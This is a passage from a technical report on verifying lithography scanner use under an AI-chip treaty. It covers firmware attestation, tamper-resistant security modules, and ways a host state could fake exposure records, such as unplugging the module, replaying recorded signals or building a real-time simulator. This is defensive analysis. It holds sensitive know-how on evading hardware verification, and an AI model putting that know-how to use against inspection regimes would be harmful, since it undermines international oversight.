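So far we have treated the scanner as a single computer, but ASML's machines have up to thirty, and a method that suits the workstation won't suit a small sensor board.

The workstation is the easy case because ASML's runs Linux on an Intel processor, and TPM 2.0 is common on such computers. A TPM is often too expensive or too large for a small controller. For these controllers, the Trusted Computing Group designed the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), which needs little more than a secret number and a way to hide it.

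The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) gives one possible formula:

device identifier = H(device secret || H(first code))

The device secret is different in every chip. At each reset, the DICE hardware or ROM code reads the secret, combines it with the hash of the first code to run, and then locks the secret until the next reset. The first code receives only the result, from which it derives a signing key. It then hashes the next layer, creates a new secret for it in the same way, and issues it a certificate. The resulting chain of certificates leads back to the manufacturer and contains a hash of every layer.

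DICE is useful here because, if the host replaces the first code, the replacement receives a different identifier and cannot derive the old key. A TPM would report the change, whereas a DICE device loses its old identity. In the basic version of DICE, however, software has to erase or protect the secrets it receives. If a flaw in approved firmware leaks one, the host may be able to impersonate the board.

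An FPGA, such as the one on the dose control board, loads a circuit description called a bitstream. Many modern FPGAs can authenticate the bitstream with a key stored in the chip before using it, which amounts to secure boot for a circuit. For measured boot, the DICE specification gives an FPGA bitstream as one example of the first code to measure. Some FPGAs can replace part of their circuit while running, so the board would also have to measure each later bitstream or permanently disable that function.

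The P4080 boards fall between these cases. Freescale does not describe a TPM or DICE in the chip, but the chip gives software access to a unique internal key only after a successful secure boot. A signed loader could use that key to attest to the program it starts. This would require new software from ASML and would be weaker than DICE, because any signed loader, including an old one, would get the same key.

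Something then has to collect these different kinds of evidence. Birkholz and colleagues describe a large network router with many plug-in cards. Each card produces evidence about its own start-up and sends it to the main card, the only one that communicates with the verifier. The main card adds evidence about the router's overall layout. In a scanner, the secure module could do the main card's job. It would pass the inspector's random number to every board, collect the signed replies, add a list of the boards that should be present, and sign the whole package. Data centres are moving in a similar direction. The attestation specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes server designs, sets requirements for both whole servers and their components.

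The package should contain a separate hash for each board rather than one hash for the whole machine. If each of 30 boards had two acceptable firmware versions, the inspector would need a list of only 60 hashes to check the boards separately, but about a billion (2³⁰) to check a single combined hash.

Large packages also fail more often. If each of the 30 boards replies correctly 99.9 percent of the time, all 30 will do so about 97 percent of the time. If inspectors questioned 314 scanners once a day, about nine would send an incomplete package each day for innocent reasons. The rules would need to allow a second attempt, and inspectors should look for boards that fail repeatedly or at suspicious times.

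### Boards that cannot attest

Some boards, especially in older machines, will probably be unable to produce evidence. The Trusted Computing Group's draft *TCG Attestation Framework Part 2* (2026) treats this as normal in complex systems and recommends a model of how the machine's components fit together. For a scanner, the model would at least prevent such a board from being left out of the statement unnoticed. The statement should list the board as present but unverified.

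The supervising card in an ASML rack may be able to help prove which firmware the other cards are running. If it sends them their firmware, it could hash each file first and include the hash in its own evidence. The hash would reveal whether the host had altered the stored file, but not whether the host had replaced the receiving card with one that accepted the genuine file and ran another. For a board with no firmware, the evidence could include a hardware product number, but a copied board could have the same number.

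How much a gap matters depends on the board. NIST, the US standards agency, addresses a related problem for computers in *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (SP 800-193; Regenscheid, 2018), which describes mechanisms to protect firmware against unauthorised changes, detect such changes, and recover from them. According to AMI, a firmware company, a computer counts as protected under the guidelines only when every critical device in it meets the requirements.

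For an exposure record, the critical boards would presumably be those that report the dose, stage positions, scan triggers, and wafer and mask identities, along with every computer that can alter these data on the way to the module. A board that only controls lens temperature might not need to attest. If the dose board could not attest, though, valid attestations from the other 29 computers would be weak evidence that light had reached the wafer. The inspector could then demand a replacement board, or treat the dose board's data as an unverified claim by the host and compare them with measurements from elsewhere.

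The way a board recovers from altered firmware needs some adjustment for a treaty. A factory operator wants the board to restore a good copy and keep running, but an inspector would want it to report the incident first, because an automatic repair could erase the only sign that someone had tried to cheat.

### Machine constants

Code is the same on every scanner of a given model, but machine constants differ between scanners and change when engineers recalibrate. If the start-up software hashed code and constants into the same register, every scanner would have its own final value, and every calibration would look like tampering. Not hashing the constants at all would be worse, since they may include the settings that turn logging on and off.

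A partial solution is to use separate TPM registers for code and constants, so that a new calibration leaves the code registers unchanged. The Trusted Computing Group's draft framework also distinguishes reference values for a whole class of components from those for a single component. ASML could publish one set of code hashes for each model, and the inspector could keep a separate file of constants for each scanner.

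Hashes are a poor way to check a number that is supposed to drift, because any change, however small, produces a completely different hash. RFC 9334 does not require an exact match, so a verifier can instead check whether a value falls within a range. For example, it might require the calibration factor to be between 0.95 and 1.05, the logging switch to be on, and the simulation setting to be off. The verifier would need the actual values for this. If ASML or the factory considered them secret, the secure module could check the values itself and report only the result.

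Each change to a sensitive setting while the scanner is running could extend a register and add a line to the log showing the old value, the new value and who authorised it. Even with 100 changes a day, a year's log would have only 36,500 lines. Deciding which of the scanner's many settings are sensitive is harder. The choice requires detailed knowledge of the machine, and it matters because a range check on the wrong settings would give false comfort.

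### Patches and secret source code

Every patch changes the firmware's hash, so the inspector needs a new reference value. If a factory installs the patch before the inspector has that value, a scanner running genuine firmware will fail the check. ASML could send the inspector the signed hash before releasing each patch, along with a deadline after which older versions are no longer acceptable. Urgent security fixes would need a faster route, so that the treaty doesn't keep factories on firmware with known flaws.

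Patches are more awkward with DICE because changing the first layer of code alters the device's identifier, and thus the keys that the code derives from it. The Trusted Computing Group leaves it to manufacturers to link the old identity with the new one. ASML could keep the first layer small and put everything likely to change in later layers. But changes to the DICE engine itself do not alter the identifier, so if the manufacturer can update the engine, the inspector has to trust the update process.

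The larger problem is what a reference value means. A match shows that the scanner is running the file ASML supplied, but the inspector may have no idea what that file does. ASML's control software contains valuable trade secrets, and the company is unlikely to hand over the source code. There are several ways around this, each with a cost:

- The inspector could accept ASML's hashes without seeing any code. This is cheap, and it would be adequate if the only worry were that the host might modify genuine software.
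- Reviewers could read the source code at ASML's offices and compile it there. If the build process always turned the same source into exactly the same file, they could confirm that the reference hash belonged to the code they had read. Reviewing millions of lines this way would take years, and they could still miss a well-hidden flaw.
- ASML could move the recording functions into a much smaller program and isolate it from the rest. Reviewers would then concentrate on perhaps some tens of thousands of lines. This seems the most promising option, but it would mean redesigning part of the scanner's software.

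Accepting the manufacturer's hashes makes sense only if the manufacturer is independent of the host. China's government could pressure SMEE, the Chinese scanner maker, to sign firmware that leaves out certain exposures. The scanner would still pass secure boot and produce a valid attestation. China might have the same worry about ASML and Western governments. The Trusted Computing Group's draft acknowledges that part of the trust in any attestation system comes from design reviews, factory audits and physical security. For scanners made by a host's own industry, most of the trust would have to come from these measures.

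The formats for exchanging such information are also unfinished. The IETF's RFC 9334 does not cover reference values and endorsements in detail. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, the IETF's list of current work, includes a later document on both, and a common wrapper for attestation messages that was still a draft in late 2025. A scanner treaty could define its own formats, so this is a minor problem.

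### Months after start-up

A scanner that started with approved firmware may be running something else months later. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) see this as the main gap in current practice in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the research organisation MITRE and two companies. A computer can pass its start-up check and later load unauthorised code, or an attacker can take over the core of its operating system, without changing the measurements taken at start-up.

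The proposed framework regularly checks three layers: the hardware and firmware, the stored application, and the behaviour of the running software. A program inside the protected part of the computer compares the evidence with the reference values and sends out only a signed verdict. This keeps the details private, which would appeal to ASML. It also saves bandwidth, since a check of the operating system's core may have to examine gigabytes of memory. But the framework relies on security features in recent processors from the likes of Intel and AMD. The PowerPC boards lack these features, though a future scanner's workstation could have them.

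Some simpler checks are available now. Through its Integrity Measurement Architecture, Linux can hash program files when it opens them and add the results to a TPM register. If an administrator started a new program on the workstation, its hash would appear in the next attestation. The repeated memory hashing in the P4080 and T4240 processors would detect if someone overwrote the control code after it had started.

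These checks miss some attacks. Hashing a program's file does not reveal code an attacker later inserts into memory. Hashing the code in memory does not reveal changes to the data it uses, which must change constantly for the scanner to work. An attacker can also exploit a flaw to run pieces of the approved code in the wrong order, which leaves every hash unchanged.

Frequent checks help against clumsy cheating, but they are much weaker against a host that understands the software well. Suppose a checker hashes the control code at random moments, once a minute on average, and each check is instantaneous. If the host runs altered code for the 36 seconds that a wafer takes, its chance of escaping detection is about 55 percent on one wafer, about 0.25 percent over ten wafers, and practically zero over the 167 wafers in the earlier example. But the host may need the altered code for only a hundredth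 of a second per wafer, while the scanner writes its record. The chance of catching it at any point in the 167 wafers is then only about 3 percent.

Inspectors could also demand restarts at unpredictable times. A restart produces new measurements and clears altered code that exists only in memory. If each one took a scanner out of production for four hours, monthly restarts would take up 48 hours a year, or 0.6 percent of the 8,000 working hours assumed earlier. Factories would object, though the lost time seems tolerable for a serious treaty. The host could break in again after each restart, but it would have to repeat the attack every month without leaving a trace in the log.

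### What a valid reply leaves open

If all thirty computers send valid, recent evidence that matches the reference values, and nobody has extracted the signing keys, the inspector has good reason to believe that the scanner started with approved firmware and settings.

The approved firmware may still have flaws that an attacker could exploit. Software with tens of millions of lines almost certainly does, and a state that owns the scanner can spend years looking for them on its own machine. Attestation lets the inspector see which scanners still run a version with a reported flaw, but it doesn't help with a flaw that only the host has found. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Attestation Architecture* (2026), another draft, warns that poor configuration can also weaken a device that is otherwise highly resistant to attack.

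The firmware may also be running correctly on false inputs. The Trusted Computing Group's third design, MARS, is smaller than a TPM and can sign readings from a hardware sensor together with the firmware measurements. This makes it harder for software to change a reading after the sensor reports it, but the group notes that MARS cannot ensure the sensor is correct. If the host replaced the detector that measures the laser pulses with a signal generator, the dose board would record false pulses or miss real ones, and its attestation would still be valid.

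## How is a tamper-resistant module built, and what would it do in a scanner?

The secure module has to protect the scanner's signing key from a host that can open the cabinets and spend years trying to extract it. The evidence on how well it could do this comes from the hardware banks use to protect their keys and from laboratory prototypes.

### Three grades of hardware

The cheapest option is a single chip, either a TPM or a secure element (the key-storing chip in bank cards and many phones). A hardware security module (HSM) is a small computer, often on a plug-in card, inside an enclosure that senses intrusion. *Can't Touch This* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2022) points out that a TPM relies on the difficulty of tampering with its tiny circuits, whereas an HSM has an active barrier around it. The most ambitious option is to fit a whole cabinet with sensors, which would guard the scanner's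 own boards and the wires between them.

| | Secure element or TPM | HSM | Sealed cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Keys inside one chip | Keys, software and working data on a small board | Existing control boards and their wiring |
| Rough cost | One to ten dollars | Thousands to tens of thousands of dollars | No market price; mostly custom engineering |
| Usual certification | Common Criteria, sometimes FIPS 140-3 | FIPS 140-3, level 3 or 4 | None for a scanner cabinet |

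These are rough market prices. An advanced scanner costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so even an expensive HSM would add little to its cost.

FIPS 140-3 is the US standard for cryptographic modules, and accredited laboratories test products against its four levels. At level 2, tampering has to leave visible traces. From level 3 up, the module has to detect someone opening its covers and erase its keys. Level 4 requires an envelope that detects penetration from any direction. Level 4 also requires multi-factor authentication and protection against extreme temperatures and voltages, according to Utimaco's *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments*, a manufacturer's page. A whole chassis can qualify as a module. For example, one Amazon key-management appliance has level 3 physical security, with a hard metal case and a tamper switch.

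Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, puts more weight on how hard an attack is. Evaluators attack the product and give each successful attack points for the time, skill and equipment it took. The product passes if even the easiest attack scores above a threshold. A certificate therefore means that breaking the product is difficult but still possible.

Two products certified at the same level can also differ a lot. In *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance*, Immler, Obermaier and colleagues compared modules from IBM and HP that both reached level 4 under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. IBM's envelope had conducting tracks on four layers, at most 0.3 millimetres apart on the finest layer, and the layout varied between devices. HP's covers had a single loop, with tracks and gaps 1 millimetre wide. HP also sold a level 3 version, and the only apparent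 difference was that the level 4 version erased its keys at extreme temperatures. A treaty should probably specify the attacks a module has to withstand, rather than just a level.

### The IBM 4758, layer by layer

The best-documented HSM is the IBM 4758, a card that went on sale in 1997 and was the first product to reach level 4. When IBM launched an earlier model, it sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook on security engineering, describes the 4758 as designed to resist funded organisations, which would include a treaty's host.

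Anderson's chapter and a cutaway drawing by one of the designers, Weingart (1999), in *The IBM 4758 Secure Cryptographic Coprocessor Hardware Architecture and Physical Security*, give the order of the layers. An attacker working inwards would meet:

1. An outer metal shield.
2. Potting, a solid resin that fills the space underneath and has to be cut, scraped or dissolved away.
3. The sensing mesh, a urethane sheet with four overlapping zigzag patterns of conducting material. A circuit inside monitors the patterns and reacts if one breaks. The potting is chemically similar to the sheet, so an attacker has trouble even finding the conductors before damaging them.
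4. An aluminium inner cover, which blocks radio emissions that could reveal the key. It sits inside the mesh so that nobody can cut a slot in it to let signals out.
5. The circuit card, with the processor, key memory, random-number generator and sensors.

The mesh improved on an earlier IBM design that had loops of fine wire in epoxy. An attacker could slowly sandblast the epoxy until the wires showed and then connect a bypass around them.

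The other sensors detect attacks that don't begin with cutting the mesh. The temperature and voltage sensors each have two thresholds: a moderate deviation resets the card, while one large enough to cause damage counts as tampering. Cold is dangerous because the type of memory that holds the keys can retain its contents without power for several seconds below about −20°C, and for minutes at the temperature of liquid nitrogen. An attacker could freeze the card, cut the power, saw through the mesh and read the memory elsewhere. The card also has a radiation sensor, because radiation can burn the contents permanently into the memory.

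The card keeps its keys in battery-backed memory so that it can erase them quickly. Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues (2001), in *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor*, explain that flash memory would be unsuitable for the keys because the card might not have enough power left to erase it. The card encrypts larger files before storing them in flash, and keeps the encryption key in the battery-backed memory. Hardware erases the keys without relying on software, which would be too slow. After the erasure, the card might still run the same programs, but it could no longer prove its identity.

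The 4758 also protects its keys from its own software. As it starts up, a one-way lock blocks access to each software layer's secrets before the next layer runs, and only a reset reopens it. In a scanner, this lock would prevent a bug in the program that signs exposure records from revealing the keys of the layers below. Anderson and his students worked on the 4758 from 2000 to 2005 without finding a way past its hardware protections, although they found sequences of legitimate commands that made its banking software leak keys.

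### What the successors changed

A later model, the 4765, has the same basic construction, but IBM (2012) lists several changes. The most important secrets sit in a special memory that the card can erase within microseconds. This memory also regularly flips all its stored bits between 0 and 1, because a key left unchanged for years leaves a physical imprint. In one older module, about 90 percent of the relevant bits reappeared when the power came back on. A separate processor now handles security, so applications cannot write to the memory that holds the code.

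A tamper event also disables a 4765 permanently, whereas IBM could revive earlier cards, though without their secrets. The disabled card still starts a diagnostic program that can help find the cause. With older cards, engineers had to take the card apart, which destroyed the evidence.

The 4765 can already do part of a scanner module's job. Anyone can send it a random number and get back a signed report with that number, the card's identity and hashes of its software. But the FIPS certificate covers only the hardware and the lowest layers of software, so a program for signing exposure records would need its own evaluation.

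The more recent 4770 can also sign with Dilithium, which is designed to resist quantum computers. NIST's *Certificate #4558* rates the 4770 at level 4 of FIPS 140-2, but the certificate has a sunset date of 21 September 2026, so a treaty drafted now would need products certified under FIPS 140-3.

### A key made from the cover

All the modules above lose their keys if the battery runs out. Immler and colleagues designed an enclosure that needs no battery because it never stores its main key. It uses a physical unclonable function (PUF), which derives a number from the small, random differences between objects from the same production line.

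The cover is a flexible circuit board with a fine mesh of electrodes. When the power comes on, a circuit underneath checks for broken or short-circuited tracks, measures the capacitances between the electrodes, and calculates a key from them. This key decrypts the module's other secrets. Drilling through the cover changes the capacitances, so the calculation no longer gives the right key. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, 2022) describes a version in which 32 electrodes produce 256 capacitances, which the circuit compares in pairs to get 128 differences.

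Temperature also changes the capacitances. The circuit has to correct for these harmless changes, but if it corrects too much, it will also cancel out the change caused by a small hole.

Immler and colleagues made 115 covers with ordinary commercial technology, measured how much they varied, and tested some of them with physical attacks and under different environmental conditions. They concluded that the design was feasible. They aimed for protection comparable to level 3, not level 4, and considered only holes at least 0.3 millimetres wide. They argue that one hole of this size is of little use to an attacker, who would need several of them, or a single hole 3 to 6 millimetres wide, to open up a chip underneath.

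The cover protects best while the power is off, because there is no key in memory to steal, but a production scanner is on nearly all the time. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which discusses similar enclosures for AI chips, estimates that deriving a key from a PUF might take seconds, and recommends adding active sensors that respond in milliseconds. A scanner module could rely on the PUF during shipping and power cuts, and on a conventional mesh circuit the rest of the time.

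### A mesh that spins

Fine meshes are expensive and only a few companies make them. Götte and Scheuermann propose spinning a coarse one instead. The mesh, made from ordinary circuit boards, rotates around the computer it protects, and an accelerometer on the moving part checks the speed. To work on the mesh by hand, an attacker would have to stop it, which raises the alarm, or rotate with it. Rotating with it would probably require a robot, because at 500 revolutions a minute, a point 10 centimetres from the axis experiences about 28 times the acceleration of gravity, and the acceleration grows in proportion to the distance.

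Götte and Scheuermann built a prototype and found that even a coarse mesh with an accelerometer made for cars gave a useful level of security. However, they tested the accelerometer on a version without the mesh's vertical sides, so the test covered only the braking sensor and not the whole barrier. The weakest point is the shaft, where the mesh moves slowly. In a scanner, the spinning module's constant vibration would also be a problem because the machine positions wafers to within nanometres. The module would therefore have to go in an outer cabinet or a separate rack.

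### Radio waves in a cabinet

A mesh is hard to wrap around a large cabinet, and engineers can't open it for repairs and reseal it. In *Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021), Staat, Tobisch and colleagues use radio waves instead. One antenna inside a metal case transmits and another receives. The signal bounces off everything in the case, so the received pattern works as a fingerprint of the contents. If the pattern differs too much from a stored reference, the system raises an alarm.

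To test this, Staat and colleagues had a robot push needles through holes in the lid. In an empty box, the system could detect a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres deep. They then used a working server with running fans and varied its processor load for ten days, which changed the processor's temperature by more than 20°C. For this test, the robot pushed needles 1 millimetre thick to a depth of 40 millimetres. The system detected 114 to 116 of 117 insertions with a laboratory instrument, and 90 to 108 with radio chips costing less than five dollars each.

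These results exclude 53 of the 170 positions the robot could reach, nearly all of them in a region of the server that the antennas covered poorly. More antennas might fix this. Staat and colleagues also suggest that a plastic needle carrying a very thin wire could be harder to detect, but they did not test one.

Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, looked at two further problems. The first was that an attacker with a copy of the case could learn how an intrusion changes the signal and transmit a second signal to cancel the change. They added a panel of 64 small reflectors that the system can switch at random, so the attacker doesn't know what to cancel. In the best frequency ranges, fewer than 10 percent of intrusions then escaped detection.

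The second problem was moving parts. The researchers set the alarm threshold with a computer's fan off, using a narrow radio band. Once the fan was on, 83 percent of measurements without a needle caused a false alarm. A higher threshold stopped the false alarms, but the system then missed 77 percent of the needles. Adjusting the reflectors to make the signal less sensitive to the fan reduced false alarms to 2.4 percent at the original threshold, and the system missed 20 percent of the needles.

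That is a large improvement, but still far from good enough to control when a key is erased. At four measurements a second, about the speed of the 2021 instrument, a 2.4 percent rate would mean more than 8,000 false alarms a day. To have only one false alarm in ten years, a system would have to get about 1.3 billion measurements right in a row. Both experiments also produced results with no false alarms, but only because the researchers set the threshold just above the harmless measurements they had collected. A scanner cabinet may also have more fans, cables and cooling equipment than a desktop computer. For now, radio sensing seems better suited to alerting the inspector to a change than to erasing keys.

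### What cryptography can protect on a circuit board

A scanner may not need sensors around every board. In *SoK*, a survey presented at the USENIX Security conference, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2025) reviewed more than fifty attacks on circuit boards and found that good security architecture, properly implemented, would have prevented most of them. They use "architecture" to mean measures such as checking signatures on stored code, encrypting data before it leaves a chip, and making chips prove their identity to one another.

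These measures work between any two chips that can do cryptography. If the dose board and the secure module shared a key, the host could tap or cut the wire between them but could not change the data unnoticed, however small or well hidden the tap was. By contrast, the value of a tamper sensor depends on how subtle an attack can be, and Harrison and colleagues found few measurements of this. Researchers mostly choose their own test cases, which makes the results hard to compare.

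Cryptography cannot protect analogue signals or simple on-off lines. In a scanner, these would include the signal from the laser's energy detector and probably some of the trigger lines that start a scan. Harrison and colleagues recommend tamper sensing to protect these signals, and to defend against attacks that aim to destroy a device or to extract secrets with very sophisticated equipment.

Architectural defenses depend on the inside of a chip being safe. This is a reasonable assumption for most products, because the features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those on a chip and far easier to modify. Harrison and colleagues consider attacks on chips realistic for a state attacker, so the chips also need protection. They would still use architectural defenses first, because these force the attacker to target the chip, which is harder than modifying the board.

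For a scanner, this suggests combining the grades. One HSM would hold the main signing key, each important board would have a cheap chip with its own key, and tamper sensors would cover the short stretches of wiring that carry unprotected signals. That should be much easier than sealing a whole cabinet, but the boards must be able to do cryptography, and some current ones may not be.

### The module's work in a scanner

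IBM (1998) wanted the 4758 to let strangers verify that they were dealing with "the real thing, doing the right thing". A scanner module would have the same purpose and three main functions.

A scanner's module should handle keys the way IBM's 4758 card does. Each card generates its own private key from a hardware source of randomness and holds the only copy, and the factory certifies the matching public key. IBM keeps no database of the private keys, so neither a burglary at IBM nor a successful attack on one card would reveal the keys of the others.

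The module would keep a counter that only goes up and number every record, so that a deleted record leaves a gap. The host could still hold back the latest records and present an earlier one as the last. To prevent this, the inspector would send a random number and ask for a signed reply with the current count. Dyer and colleagues list protected counters among the applications that can run entirely inside the 4758, without relying on the host.

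The module would also sign the firmware measurements and a summary of each wafer's exposure record, together with the counter value and a hash of the detailed data.

The signing load stays small even for a scanner three times as fast as the one in the earlier examples. At 300 wafers an hour, with 100 fields on each, it would print 30,000 fields an hour, or 8.3 a second. Assume each field takes 100 laser pulses, 200 microseconds apart.

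| What the module signs | Signatures per second | Time available for each |
|---|---|---|
| Every wafer | 0.08 | 12 seconds |
| Every field | 8.3 | 120 milliseconds |
| Every pulse, on average | 830 | 1.2 milliseconds |
| Every pulse, during a scan | 5,000 | 0.2 milliseconds |

The original 4758 could make about 20 signatures a second with 1,024-bit RSA keys, which are too short to be safe today. Its successor in 2000 could make over 200, according to IBM. Hardware from the 1990s was therefore fast enough to sign every field. A cheap security chip can do so today if it takes less than 120 milliseconds per signature. Signing every pulse is impractical, but hashing the pulse data first removes the need to.

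The best arrangement is probably a mixture, in which the scanner sends the module a hash of each field's data as soon as the field is finished. The module would add each one to a running hash, as a TPM does with firmware, and sign the result at the end of the wafer. The host would then have a fraction of a second to alter a field's data, rather than 12 seconds. At 8,000 working hours a year, the scanner would produce 2.4 million signed summaries. If each took up 5 kilobytes, including a quantum-resistant signature, they would total 12 gigabytes a year, which fits on a memory stick.

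### False alarms and erased keys

The module must be sensitive enough to tampering to be useful to the inspector, without erasing its key so easily that false alarms become a nuisance to the factory. Anderson's chapter lists vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference as causes of false alarms, but describes temperature as the worst.

An HSM can fail in transit because it has to be armed from the moment it leaves the factory, or someone could tamper with it on the way. Aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C, and Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that were dead on arrival. IBM ships the 4770 in an insulated box with gel packs and warns that temperatures below −34°C or above 60°C can make it permanently inoperable. Its operating range is 5°C to 40°C. The air in a chip factory is well within that range, but a failed fan inside a cabinet could push the module out of it.

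Scanners also vibrate, so the module belongs in an electronics cabinet, away from the fast-moving wafer stages. A mesh with no moving parts should tolerate the remaining vibration, but a swaying cable might trigger a false alarm in a radio sensor.

A power cut is harmless while the battery works. If the battery fails or someone removes it, the module permanently loses its keys, including the one the factory certified. The 4765 gives a warning when the battery runs low, but keeping batteries fresh over a scanner's long life is a separate problem. For the radio system, Staat and colleagues treat even a temporary loss of power to the sensor as a loss of integrity, because someone could have changed the contents of the case in the meantime.

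Repairs are harder to deal with because engineers have to open cabinets and replace boards. The 4765 records a warning but keeps its secrets if someone pulls the card out of its slot. A scanner module could do the same when a cabinet door opens, and include the event in its next signed report. A radio-monitored cabinet needs a new reference measurement after each repair. If the host had planted a device during the repair, the new reference would include it, and the device would not trigger the alarm. An inspector, or somebody the inspector trusts, would therefore have to be present during each repair.

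If the module erases its key, the inspector can still use the public key to verify the records it signed earlier. But the module can't sign new ones, and the inspector can't tell from a distance whether the cause was an attack, a dead battery or a heatwave. The 4765 stores the type of tamper event where the host's computer can read it, but without a key the card can't sign this information, so the host could change it. To find the cause, the inspector would need to collect the module and examine it in a laboratory.

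False alarms would be frequent enough that inspectors could easily get used to assuming an innocent cause. If each of the 314 EUV scanners that ASML counted in 2026 had a module that averaged one false alarm every ten years, inspectors would face about 31 dead modules a year, or one every 12 days. If hosts also attacked one module a year, only one in 32 erasures would be due to an attack.

A dishonest host could exploit this by deliberately overheating the module and running the scanner until a replacement arrived. On the earlier round figures, one scanner can account for about 300 large AI chips an hour, or about 50,000 in a week. The treaty could require the scanner to stop until a new module was installed. The host might ignore that rule, but it could be enforced by designing the scanner so that it can't run without a working module. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*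 suggests something similar for AI chips, which is to encrypt firmware or calibration data that the chip needs, so that losing the key disables it. In a scanner, the machine constants would be the obvious data to encrypt.

This would make every false alarm very expensive. A factory would probably accept it only with a backup module, in a different cabinet and with its own battery, so that a single fault could not stop production. If both modules lost their keys in the same week, the inspector would have good reason to visit.

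## How could the module know that the recorded exposures are the real ones?

A secure module could keep its key safe and still sign a false exposure record, because the data reach it through sensors, boards and cables that the host can open. Its signature would show only that nobody had changed the data after they arrived.

### A camera that signed a forgery

Nikon, which makes both scanners and cameras, had this problem with a camera in 2025. On 27 August it released firmware that let its Z6 III sign pictures under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from. The signature was meant to let a newspaper check that a picture came from a real camera and that nobody had altered it. Nikon confirmed a flaw on 4 September and suspended the service.

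The flaw was in the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several shots into one picture. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* (2025) describes how the photographer Adam Horshack exploited it. He copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6 III's memory card, then used the Z6 III to combine it with a black frame. The Z6 III signed the result as a genuine photograph. Horshack later packed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an airliner into Nikon's raw format, and the camera signed that too.

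In 2025, Horshack used a path the designers had left open to get image data from elsewhere to the signing step, without compromising the signing key. An older Nikon system had failed in the more familiar way. Schneier's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* recounts that the company ElcomSoft found it could extract the private key from the camera.

Nikon then withdrew every certificate it had issued, but cameras that stayed offline could go on signing, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). The usual checking tools accepted their pictures because, by default, they did not check whether Nikon had withdrawn a certificate. The tools rejected the forgeries when that check was switched on. An inspector's software should make the check compulsory.

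A scanner probably has many more functions than a camera that could let stored or simulated data into the exposure record. It runs test scans, repeats interrupted jobs, and has a simulation setting. Reviewers of its signing software would have to find every such function.

### What each way of cheating would demand

The host could disconnect the module while the scanner runs, feed it false signals, or drive the stages and the light source from substitute electronics. Nobody seems to have published cost estimates for these attacks, so the estimates here are rough and based on the general design of scanners.

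If the scanner can work without the module, the host can easily print wafers off the record by unplugging the module, printing them, and plugging it back in. The module's counter shows no gap because it only counts exposures made while the module is connected, so the scanner appears to the inspector to have been idle. The working year of 8,000 hours assumed earlier leaves 760 hours for repairs and idling, and printing 10,000 large AI chips would take 33 hours, or about 4 percent of that. The module could record the loss of its input signals, but it also loses them when engineers switch the machine off for maintenance.

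How hard it is to fake exposure records depends on where the module gets its data. If it receives finished log files, a programmer with administrator access could probably write a script to fake them within days. If it receives electrical signals from the boards, the host needs equipment that imitates scan triggers, pulse energies and stage positions with microsecond timing. A good laboratory has instruments that can do this, and a small team could perhaps build the rig for a few million dollars.

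The easiest way for a host to produce convincing signals is to record them from the scanner itself. The host could record a week of real phone-chip production and play the signals back to the module while printing AI chips. The module could prevent simple playback by making unpredictable requests and checking that the signals match them. For example, it could choose the order in which the scanner prints the fields, or request a tiny, harmless change in dose on a random field. The host would then need a simulator that responds in real time. ASML already has simulators for testing its control software, so a state could probably build one, though it would take much longer than making a recording.

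Replacing the control electronics is far harder. Zhang and Huang describe hundreds of actuators and hundreds of thousands of sensors in a scanner, and estimate that the control system accounts for almost a third of the machine's cost, or about $50 million for a $150 million scanner. Getting finished components to work together takes more than a third of a typical development project, and Zhang and Huang describe this stage as hard to predict.

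The cost alone would not deter a state, because on the earlier figures one scanner could account for 2.4 million large AI chips a year before defects, worth $24 billion at an assumed $10,000 each. Time and expertise are bigger obstacles, and the host would need a scanner to experiment on.

But the host could keep the maker's boards for the difficult work and replace only the parts that report to the module. The module should therefore take its data from parts that the scanner needs to print well, so that replacing them means redoing the difficult work. Faking the records is also harder if they have to match evidence from outside the control system, such as the laser's own pulse count and the electricity meter, and pass statistical checks.

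### Four places to attach the module

The table compares four places where the module could get its data. It is based on Zhang and Huang's description of the control system, but its security judgements are inferences.

| Attachment point | What the module sees | What it misses | Effect on timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workstation log | Wafer, mask, recipe, fields, dose and times, as the software reports them | Any falsification in the workstation or below it | None, since the data arrive after the exposure |
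| Synchronisation bus | The trigger for every scan | Wafer, mask and dose, and any scan triggered by another route | Negligible if the module only listens |
| Dose control board | The energy and time of every laser pulse | Wafer, mask and stage position, and whether the pulses were real | Small if the board sends copies between pulses |
| Sensors with their own keys | Light and movement, authenticated where the sensor measures them | Physical tricks at the sensor, and the identity of the mask | Small if each sensor authenticates totals |

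The workstation log is the easiest source to connect and contains nearly everything an inspector wants to know, but it is also the easiest to falsify, so the module can't rely on it alone.

A module listening on the synchronisation bus could count fields independently of the log. If the log listed 50 fields on a wafer and the bus carried 60 triggers, the extra ten would need explaining. The module must not sit in the path of the signals, because a delay could spoil the exposure. Zhang and Huang's rule of thumb is that anything needing a response in under a millisecond belongs in hardware. Even a module that only listens would slightly load an electrical bus, so the maker would have to test the effect. Zhang and Huang mention optical fibre for longer distances, where a splitter could divert a little of the light to the module without delaying the rest.

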